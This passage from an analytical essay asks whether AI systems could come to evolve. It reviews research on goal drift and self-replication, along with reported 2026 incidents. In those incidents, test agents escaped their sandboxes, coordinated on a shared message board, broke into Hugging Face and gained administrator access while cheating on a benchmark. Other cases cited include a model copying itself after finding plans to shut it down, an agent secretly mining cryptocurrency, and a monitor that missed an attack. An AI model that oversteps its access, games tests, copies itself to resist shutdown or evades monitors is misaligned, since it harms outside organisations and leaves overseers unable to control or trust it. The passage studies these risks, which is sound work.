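Not all copies are exact. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs more cheaply, and the compressed model can behave slightly differently from the original. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so even the same copy can give different answers to the same input.

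Memories can change an agent's conduct more than either of these. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of a single memory by comparing how an agent behaves when the memory is intact and when it is neutralised. The method compares the agent's next action, including which tool it chooses and what it asks the tool to do, and then the eventual outcome. A memory counts as a cause of harm if neutralising it prevents a security violation or allows a failed task to succeed.

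An agent can also go wrong without any change in its goals. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases in which an agent has the current facts available but acts on old or incomplete ones. For example, an agent whose spending limit was lowered from $500 on Monday to $300 on Tuesday might spend $400 on Wednesday. Someone who saw only the spending couldn't tell whether the agent had overlooked the new limit or stopped trying to follow it.

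### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers use "goal drift" to mean an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, which is unrelated to random drift in small populations. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agents then received news stories and emails that favoured a conflicting goal, for instance with arguments that pension funds needed higher returns, but they received no instruction to change goals.

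The drift score compared each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 60 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks, when it would otherwise have put in 80 per cent, scored 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other reduced drift substantially.

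A harder test examined whether agents that pursue something as a means come to treat it as an end. This bears on fears about power-seeking, since money and influence are useful means to many goals. The agents first had to make profits as a step towards cutting emissions, and then had to switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the wrong stocks it already held. The other agents also drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones.

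To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the record was not the main cause. They then restored the other messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, and drift grew as the random replies accumulated. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

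In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the investment test with newer models, mostly from 2025. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longest test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the unsuitable stocks.

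An agent's own history could have the same effect. Menon and colleagues ran each model for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profits, then rewrote its instructions to say the goal was to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The Sonnet version that reasons before answering was much better at adopting the new goal.

The results depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents were instructed to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while messages urged them to go by how ill each patient was. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, though many people would have preferred them to treat the sickest patients first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, they also recovered better than they had in the investment test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than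 managing a fund.

Inherited drift resembles Yudkowsky's prions, because the fault passes from one agent to the next outside the file that the checksum protects. Yudkowsky dismissed prions because a missing carbon atom would hardly affect how fast a nanodevice copied itself. That reason doesn't apply to inherited drift, because a record of earlier decisions can determine whether an agent follows its instructions. If owners pass such records on to new agents, selection could act on the records even among agents with identical weights.

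Weights still have a strong influence. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave each coding agent 12 tasks and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by not repeating a security check, but they planted comments in the code in favour of the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It was much less likely to drift when the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly obeyed both rules.

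GPT-5 mini abandoned its instructions in favour of a value that it had probably acquired in training. This supports premise 3 to some extent, since goals in the weights can outlast goals in a prompt. But anyone able to add comments to the code could also stop an agent from following legitimate orders by inventing a security problem. Trained values did not always favour safety either. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke a rule that protected users' privacy in response to comments claiming that anonymous data was less useful.

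These experiments gave agents only simple choices between two goals. The 2025 models resisted drift better than their predecessors, and newer models may resist it better still. The results still refute the claim that identical weights guarantee identical goals in practice. They don't show that drift makes agents selfish, since the agents drifted towards lower emissions, higher profits or better security, depending on the pressure and their training.

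### When the world changes around a goal

An agent whose instructions and weights never change can keep to its goal perfectly and still end up doing something its owner never intended. If a government insured everyone, an instruction to treat insured patients first would no longer give anyone priority. If the companies in a fund moved their dirtiest factories to outside suppliers, the fund's emissions would fall while global emissions stayed the same.

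A law's wording can stay the same while its interpretation changes. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but courts have changed their minds about which punishments the words cover. An AI's weights preserve more than wording. They also contain habits of interpretation learned from many examples. Those habits may settle new cases that resemble old ones, but they are less dependable in situations that did not exist when the developers trained the model, such as a customer base made up mostly of AI agents.

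Developers could instead tie a goal to people's current wishes, for example by telling an AI to do whatever the hospital's managers currently want. The instruction stays the same, but what it requires changes with the managers' views. This may be safer than a fixed list of aims, but the AI must keep identifying the right people and understanding them correctly. A takeover of the hospital, for example, could make it unclear who the managers are.

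### Checking against a stored original

An agent might remedy drift by auditing itself. It could keep its original weights, instructions and software, run that version on the decisions it now faces, and check whether the two versions agree. Checking against the original is much better than comparing each version only with the one before. If every version agrees with its predecessor in 99 per cent of cases and the differences never cancel out, each comparison will show little change, but the hundredth successor will agree with the original in only about 37 per cent of cases.

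The timing of the audit also matters. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that goal drift is hard to detect because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may come after an agent has wasted a lot of work. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to train a separate steering agent to detect drift and correct it during the task.

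The original also needs information about what has happened since it was made. Otherwise, its answers may differ from the current agent's only because its information is out of date. But if it reads the agent's full record, it may drift in the same way, as some models did in the investment test. Someone would have to supply the facts without the agent's past decisions, which is difficult if most of the facts come from the agent's own reports.

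Even a well-informed original can't settle every disagreement. A checksum works because there is one correct file, but nobody has a complete list of correct decisions, and an agent that has learned from experience ought to differ from its original in some cases. In *The control problem*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant accuses another of "attributing a magical quality to error correction code" by extending it from stored data to how a whole system operates. The criticism is fair if the claim is that error correction can guarantee good behaviour. Stored originals can still show people where an agent has changed, so that they can decide whether they approve.

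An audit also requires someone willing to act on its result. By Omohundro's argument, an agent has a reason to audit itself while it still has its original goals, but once those goals have changed, it has a reason to protect the new ones and avoid the audit. It is therefore safer for people or a separate system to hold the original and run the test. However, Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction, and if the original had a fault, every audit would help to restore that fault.

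At stage 1, exact copying mostly helps people, because developers can test one copy of a model and know that the others have the same weights. It matters less at stage 2, because an AI that designs a new successor isn't copying itself, unless it makes a locked copy like those in Harris's model. At stage 3, the AI systems that allocate chips might also hold the originals and run the audits, so people would need an independent way to check the results.

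A self-copying AI at stage 4 could easily calculate checksums, so it probably wouldn't mutate at random. But auditing its behaviour would take computing power away from making copies. Suppose one copy in a million skipped the audit, because someone tampered with it or it redesigned itself, and therefore spread 5 per cent faster. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 283 generations, and exact copying would keep any of them from regaining the audit by accident.

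## Whether control of computing power and deployment is control of reproduction

An AI model's weights do nothing until a computer loads them, and a computer needs electricity and an owner willing to pay for it. Animals find their own food and mates, but models have so far depended on people for everything they need in order to multiply. This suggests an objection to the claim that AI could evolve against human wishes:

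1. A model reproduces only if it has weights, chips, electricity and money.
2. People and companies own all of these and can withhold them.
3. So no model can spread unless people allow it, and whoever grants the resources decides which traits spread.

Harris assumes premise 2 in his model of self-designing AI, with the qualification that people control computing resources "at least at the time of writing".

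Premise 1 will remain true however autonomous AI becomes, since even an AI that steals computing power needs chips. Premise 2 equates owning a resource with being able to withhold it. But owners can fail to withhold a resource because somebody takes it without their knowledge, or because switching off what it runs would now do them too much harm.

### What a self-sustaining population would need

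Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the combined abilities to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new challenges. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute divided replication into four abilities that it could test separately: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those machines without coming back under human control. A population with all four abilities could last indefinitely, but to evolve it would also need differences that its members pass on to their copies.

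| Requirement | Who holds it in late 2026 | How firm the hold is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers hold those of closed models, and anyone can download those of open ones | Fairly firm for closed models, lost for open ones |
| Chips and electricity | Mostly large companies, with many smaller owners | Firm over the quantities that training needs, weak over the few chips that run a small model |
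| Income | People, companies and the banks that check identities | Fairly firm, though free services and stolen access reduce the need for money |
| Persistence | The operators of each machine and their security staff | Uneven, because some operators notice intrusions late or never |
| Heritable variation | Developers and users who retrain models or rewrite instructions | Weak wherever an agent can edit files that later agents will use |

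Large-scale computing is concentrated. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which was less than half of a world total of more than 12 million. Nobody could secretly assemble a large enough share of this to train a frontier model. But one ten-thousandth of 12 million is 1,200 chips, which could run 1,200 copies of a small open-weight model that fits on one chip. Concentration therefore gives people much more control over training new frontier models than over copying small existing ones.

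### Tests of self-replication

The best model in AISI's first round of tests had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 types of task. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its tries will meet it. Models were good at renting computers from cloud companies. They never passed the kind of identity check banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. AISI reasons that a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate itself, but that one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

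Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

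Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told 32 AI systems to make a working copy of themselves on a machine the systems could already use. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

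Pan and colleagues also tested for replication without instructing a system to replicate. While working on another task, a system found signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself elsewhere to keep pursuing its long-term goal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accurately cite this as replication without explicit prompting. But the researchers had designed the situation to see whether a system would copy itself, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

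*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) added the missing stage of breaking in. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there with the software that makes it an agent, and check that the copy answered questions. Closed models can't access their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, to install.

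| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

When Claude installs Qwen, the offspring resembles Qwen. Claude acts like an infected cell that builds new HIV particles, so its 81 per cent measures how well it hosts another lineage. But the open models in the experiment did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. In another test, the researchers gave it one prompt on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each copy launching the next attack. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and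 the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

Such a chain would grow in the wild if the average copy founded more than one successor before somebody removed it, and would die out if the average were below one. A copy that succeeds a third of the time would have to find more than three suitable machines to keep the population growing. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so a copy would have ample time against targets this easy.

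The test servers were easier than real targets. Each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the agent knew where to find each server. If one in a thousand attempts on real targets succeeded, a copy trying suitable machines one at a time, at 45 minutes each, would need about a month to produce one successor, and most copies would be gone by then. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding machines that are exposed, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, a stage they did not test. Such machines are still a small fraction of servers on the internet.

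Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a reason to add safeguards but has dropped it from the relevant thresholds, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

### Models that left their test environments

In 2026 several developers found that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken into real organisations. The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to a training run in May, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note in a shared software store asking whether other agents had a missing file. Other agents found the store and began using it as a message board. They also discovered how to reach the internet through it and shared the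 method with one another.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not grasp its significance. In July, OpenAI rebuilt the store after the agents' activity had crashed it. The rebuild happened to wipe the board. OpenAI then resumed testing, and agents had a new board by 8 July. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

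The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the right answer. They kept going because they had read online that the test would also check how they got the answer, although OpenAI's version did not. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

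Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents, and later a fourth. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was not. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

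Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment, but revised that view in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, but when researchers re-ran the episode with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

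Meta confirmed a similar intrusion by one of its models, which The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration by the same testing partner. AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which its security team discovered on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers.

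These cases refute the idea that a developer controls whatever a model does on the developer's own machines. They are much weaker evidence about reproduction. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in the incidents it described in July, and OpenAI does not mention any copying of weights by its models in its account. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number, it looked for money to pay for one and failed, which suggests that income is still an obstacle. It then found a free service that did not require a number.

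### From escape to evolution

An AI has escaped once it acts outside the limits people set for it. It has copied itself if a second working instance runs somewhere else, and it persists if its copies outlast attempts to remove them. Evolution also requires heritable differences that affect how many successors each copy leaves.

Each step can occur without the next. The agents in OpenAI's tests escaped without copying themselves. Conficker, a 2008 computer worm, was still running on hundreds of thousands of machines years later, but its new versions came from its creators, not from changes that arose as it spread.

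Engineered bacteria that escape containment don't necessarily survive for long. *From domination to partnership* reports that the best laboratory safeguards fail in about one cell in 10¹¹. A litre of dense culture can hold 10¹² cells, so about ten might escape. Yet in the few large field releases, the engineered bacteria declined rapidly or were absorbed into the local community, because established microbes outcompeted them. An escaped AI might fare just as badly if it had to compete for chips with the chip owners' programs.

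Rana and Singh's five properties are meant to show whether an agent system could become a lineage. The table applies them to two of the cases above to help locate the missing steps. The entries are judgments based on the published accounts.

| Property | Air and colleagues' chain of copies | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances without human help | Yes, after one prompt from a person | No: OpenAI's test software started the agents |
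| Passes on lasting components | Yes: weights, software and prompt | Partly: notes, passwords and methods remained for later agents |
| Varies those components | Hardly: each copy received the same weights and prompt | Yes: agents added to one another's methods |
| Faces selection pressures | Hardly: easy targets, and only three copies in a row | Yes: methods that got past the controls stayed in use |
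| Has access to outside resources | Yes, on machines the researchers supplied | Yes, including other companies' servers |

The first case had reproduction with almost no variation. In the second, the methods varied and accumulated, but the agents did not reproduce. Neither was a complete evolutionary loop, but no technical barrier prevents someone from combining them. A self-copying agent that kept notes on what had worked and passed them to its copies would have all five properties.

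Agents have already used what other agents left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator password for itself. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, in AISI's tests, reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. This kind of inheritance can therefore pass from one developer's lineage to another's.

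Rana and Singh would make release depend on this sort of assessment. They want records of each lineage, independent logs of an agent's riskiest actions, and shutdown tests, fixed in advance, that show whether an agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. They also point out that deception matters more in a system with these properties, because a deceptive variant can outlast a single conversation, combine with other variants and spread.

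### How partial control selects for evasion

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that unless people control AI reproduction perfectly, their attempts to control it will select most strongly for whatever escapes. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose an infection of a billion bacteria includes ten that resist a drug. One course kills 99.99 per cent of the ordinary bacteria but only 10 per cent of the resistant ones, leaving about 100,000 ordinary bacteria and nine resistant ones. If the survivors all grow back at the same rate and the patient takes the drug again, the ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria rises 9,000-fold with each course. The resistant share of the infection rises from one in 100 million to one in 11,000 after the first course, 45 per cent after the second and more than 99.9 per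 cent after the third.

The drug only had to spare the bacteria that already had resistance mutations, not cause the mutations itself. *Recognition–decision–execution* notes that even doses too low to stop bacteria from growing can favour resistant variants. According to *Understanding and translating evolutionary adaptations in animals exposed to contaminated diets*, bacteria can also pick up a resistance gene from a neighbour, much as OpenAI's agents got round the controls using methods that others had posted.

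For AI, the equivalent of the drug would be a scanner that finds and deletes unauthorised copies. Air and colleagues' copies differed in ways that could affect detection, because each agent chose how to move files and arrange software on the new machine. But each agent made those choices afresh, so a copy that happened to avoid detection would not pass on its method, and deleting the others would not make the next generation harder to find. Selection for evasion would begin once copies inherited their methods, for instance through a shared file of notes.

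The warning also leaves out how many bacteria survive. In the example, treatment raised the proportion of resistant bacteria but cut the total by a factor of 10,000, and a healthy immune system might have killed the remaining 100,009. Strong but imperfect control can work the same way on AI. Suppose an escaped agent and each of its copies would make two copies if left alone, and defenders stop 90 per cent of those copies. Each agent then produces 0.2 surviving copies on average, and the first agent's descendants total 0.25 on average (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on). If defenders stop only 55 per cent, each agent produces 0.9 surviving copies on average, and the first agent has an average of nine descendants before the line dies out.

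If one new copy in a thousand carries a heritable change that lets it evade the defenders, a thousand escapes will produce an average of 0.25 evasive variants under the strict regime and nine under the lax one. Both regimes are imperfect and favour evasion, but the lax one produces 36 times as many evasive variants on average. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that people shouldn't expect an imperfect control to keep working, but it doesn't follow that such a control is useless or harmful.

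### Computer malware as a precedent

Boudry accepts that attempts to wipe out feral AI would breed hardier strains, but the history of computer viruses leads him to expect an arms race that neither side wins for good. A new virus has a temporary advantage because defenders do not recognise it yet, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition. But defenders update their software well before every computer is infected. Boudry thinks only an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could break this pattern.

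Software can spread faster than people can respond to it. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, long before anyone could update them. It did limited damage mainly because it carried no instructions to destroy or steal data. Most of the world's computers were safe because they did not run the software it attacked, so differences in software protected them more than a fast response did.

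AI agents are in some ways much worse at spreading than computer worms. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes and ran on ordinary servers. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as much, and need expensive chips. Each copy takes most of an hour to set up, and anyone who looks can see the file transfers and busy chips. Smaller models and more widespread chips will reduce these disadvantages but are unlikely to remove them soon.

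An agent that meets an obstacle can try another way in, which gives it an advantage over a virus that alters its own code. Such a virus usually changes its appearance but still does the same thing, so a defence against what it does will keep working. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), criminals used a group of agents to steal thousands of passwords in under six hours, and the agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. Ordinary malware also depends on its authors for new ideas, so arresting them or seizing their servers can end its development, a weakness that an agent producing its own variants would not have.

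OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, had it been running on those tests. This gives some support to Boudry's hope that docile AI will help defenders. But one type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

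Boudry's comparison with parasites, which rarely wipe out their hosts, is a good reason to doubt that feral AI would kill everyone, but avoiding extinction is a low standard for safety. HUN-REN mentions rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Rabies has never threatened the survival of any large species, yet it kills almost every person who develops symptoms. Self-copying agents could similarly do lasting damage to banks and hospitals without being clever or numerous enough to endanger humanity.

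### Weights that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models have already given away the first item on the list of requirements, the weights. In a few of Air and colleagues' runs, agents worked out on their own that the model was public and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on. An agent that does this needs to transfer only its instructions and notes, which are tiny compared with the 119 gigabytes of weights, and can download the weights to the new machine.

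Safety training offers little protection because users can remove it. The larger Qwen model refused 62 per cent of the time in the first stage of the experiment, often on the grounds that the task was unauthorised. But the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task.

The cost of running a copy is also modest. Air and colleagues put the rent of a chip for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent, or nothing if it ran on a chip somebody else paid for. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* mentions an agent called ROME that, during its training, secretly diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency. ROME was one agent on machines its developers owned, not a self-supporting population, but the case shows that computing power can be a source of income.

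People keep some control even over open models, because every copy depends on a machine that someone owns. Cloud companies can refuse a customer, websites can remove a model, and the owner of a chip can turn it off. But no one person can refuse permission for all the copies, or even count them, so Premise 2 is true of each copy but not of the lineage.

### The right to switch off and the ability to do it

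After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found evidence of a problem. These cases illustrate premise 2, because the models stopped when the owners of the machines withheld them. The decisions cost money and delayed research, but the models involved were being tested or trained, and no hospital or bank had to close.

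An AI system is harder to shut down when people rely on it. Suppose a government office replaces all but 250 of its 5,000 benefit-claims staff with an AI system. Ten years later, the minister can still legally shut the system down, but the remaining staff can process only one claim in twenty, and the people who knew how to handle the rest have left. Unless a replacement is ready, the minister will probably tolerate faults that would have ruled the system out at the start.

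Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a general argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence companies and governments partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work, institutions will have less need to consider what people want. Any one company or country that holds back from using AI will be at a competitive disadvantage. No AI has to escape or disobey for this to happen, and the people in charge may keep all their formal powers.

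People can completely control the reproduction of a crop and still depend on it, as they do with wheat. Farmers decide where every field of wheat grows and could legally stop sowing it next year, but that would cause a famine. Depending on wheat in general has not stopped people from breeding it, and farmers often change varieties when a new one yields more or resists a disease.

A hospital that can't do without AI still selects among models if it can replace one with another in a week. A hospital whose records, staff training and equipment all fit one model has lost that choice, and the model will stay in use even if a safer one appears. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with dependence on AI in general as well as dependence on a single model, because people who can choose only among AIs have less say than people who can also choose to do without them. Dependence on a single model matters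 more for the narrower question of who controls reproduction. Buyers can guard against it by keeping an alternative model ready and practising the switch.

At stage 1, the objection is therefore largely sound for closed models that customers could replace, and unsound for open ones. At stage 2, it holds up better than most other objections, because a limit on chips works regardless of what the AI proposes or whether anyone understands the design. Its weakness at stage 2 is that people must judge more candidates while rivals judge faster.

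At stage 3, people may still own every chip while AI systems decide what runs on them. A committee that can veto any decision but receives 10,000 a day will in practice veto very few. It could keep some control by setting overall limits, such as a maximum share of computing power for any one lineage, if it could measure those shares without relying on the systems that benefit from them.

Premise 2 is false at stage 4 because the AI obtains machines without permission, though owners can still disconnect any machine they know about. A company can cut the power to its own data centre in minutes. But to remove a population spread thinly over other people's computers, someone would have to find each copy and persuade or compel the computer's owner to act, and remove copies faster than the remaining ones could replace them.

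## Whether foresighted agents could agree to end selection

The owners of computers are not the only ones who might want to stop AI systems from multiplying at one another's expense. Very intelligent AI systems could see where such a contest leads, dislike the result and stop it themselves. Boudry and Friederich end their paper on this possibility, asking why AIs that surpass people in every respect would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution". The objection runs as follows:

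1. Blind selection continues only while nobody decides what reproduces.
2. Intelligent agents will foresee what it produces, and most will not want that.
3. They will be able to agree on limits to reproduction and enforce them.
4. So blind selection among advanced AI systems will end before it makes them selfish.

Boudry and Friederich call the idea tentative and base it on a trend. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and people control much of the breeding. People also codify and redesign laws and languages that once developed without a plan. If human intelligence has limited natural selection this much, greater intelligence should limit it further.

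The trend supports premise 2 better than premise 3. A farmer can control a herd without the cows' agreement, but AI systems that wanted to end selection among themselves would have to cooperate with one another.

### A single order at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that evolution might keep producing more capable beings while eliminating everything people value. For example, digital minds that worked without rest might displace those that spent time on friendship and humour. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which agents did best.

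Such a policy would need what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. It could still allow plenty of competition, much as a state lets shops compete on price but forbids them to destroy one another's property.

Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes three ways to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent it, or independent powers might coordinate without a common ruler. Defence might also become so much stronger than attack that each group could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders did while no farming people had ships that could reach them.

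Assadi calculates a minimum probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that each of the three will fail to appear. Someone who gives each a 40 per cent chance of appearing, even if the others fail, would put the minimum at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, that person would have to give each a chance of nearly 80 per cent, although no state has ever ruled the whole world. The calculation assumes that competition always leads to an evolutionary future when all three are missing. Assadi admits that many practices have survived despite being a disadvantage in competition, but suspects that technology has changed too fast for selection to remove them.

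### Why foresight is not enough

Premises 2 and 3 conflate four things: foresight, a shared preference for restraint, the ability to make binding promises, and the ability to detect and stop those who break them.

In Assadi's main historical example, the spread of farming, foresight alone would have achieved little. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. A band of hunter-gatherers that foresaw this would still have had to farm, move away or die.

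The same problem appears in a simple game. Suppose 100 AI lineages share a supply of chips, and each can either limit its copying or race to copy itself. Racing gives a lineage 10 units of benefit but takes 1 unit from every lineage, itself included, through crowding and conflict. A lineage is therefore 9 units better off if it races, whatever the others do. Yet if all 100 race, each gains 10 units and loses 100, which leaves it 90 units worse off than if all had held back. Every lineage can work this out in advance and still do better by racing. Economists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

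Shared preferences can change the outcome. If every lineage cared about each of the others a tenth as much as about itself, it would count the harm to the other 99 as 9.9 units, more than the gain of 9.

Binding promises can help lineages that care only about themselves. Assadi describes a proposal for climate treaties in which each country puts money in escrow and loses it by breaking the rules. In the game, if inspectors catch half of those who race, a deposit of more than 18 units makes racing unprofitable. If they catch only one in ten, the deposit must exceed 90 units, the agreement's full value to each member.

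### When a few stay outside

Deposits do not restrain agents that never sign the agreement. If those agents multiply faster than the signatories, near-complete coverage only delays the point at which they become the majority. Suppose one agent in a million stays outside and multiplies 10 per cent faster than those that keep to the agreement. The outsiders would make up half the population after about 145 generations, compared with about 48 if one agent in a hundred had stayed outside.

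At one generation every seven weeks, 145 generations would take nearly 20 years. At one an hour, they would take six days.

An agreement lasts much longer if its members find and remove outsiders:

| Outsiders removed in each generation | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|
| None | They make up half the population after 145 generations |
| 5% | They make up half after about 314 generations |
| 9% | They make up half after about 13,800 generations |
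| 20% | They shrink to a thousandth of their original share in about 54 generations |

Removing one in eleven defectors, or 9.1 per cent, each generation exactly cancels their faster growth. Even if one member in a million broke away every generation, removing 20 per cent of the defectors each time would hold their share at about eight in a million. Enforcement can therefore be far from perfect, but it has to last as long as the agreement does and keep up with defectors that get better at hiding.

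### Cells and families

An adult human body holds some 30 trillion cells, nearly all descended from one fertilised egg. These cells share almost all their genes, so a liver cell that stops dividing when it should helps pass on copies of its own genes through the egg or sperm cells. The body also controls its cells. Most can divide only a limited number of times, many with damaged DNA destroy themselves, and immune cells kill others that look abnormal. Mutations can still disable these controls one by one, and the World Health Organization estimates that about one person in five develops cancer.

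The body suppresses selection among its cells through common descent and policing, since cells have no foresight. This suppression only has to last a few decades, because each child starts again from a single cell and the parents' tumours are almost never passed on. AI systems that wanted to end selection permanently would need policing that lasted much longer, or some equivalent of restarting from a single cell.

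Boudry and Friederich cite falling birth rates as one sign that natural selection is weakening in humans. In many countries, parents began to have fewer children after infant mortality fell, without any treaty or enforcement. This shows that foresighted individuals can choose to reproduce more slowly than they could. But selection depends on differences in family size, which can remain large even when the average family is small.

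Suppose one family in a thousand belongs to a group whose couples have four children, while other couples have 1.6. If all the children follow their parents' example, the group makes up half the population after seven or eight generations, or about two centuries. If four in ten of its children adopt the majority's habits instead, the group levels off at a third of the population. The Amish, a real group of this kind, have grown in North America from a few thousand in 1900 to about 400,000, mostly because they have large families and most of their children stay.

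Birth rates have been falling for too few generations to show whether the decline will last. An AI lineage that produced a new version every seven weeks would go through eight generations in just over a year.

### Treaties and AI companies

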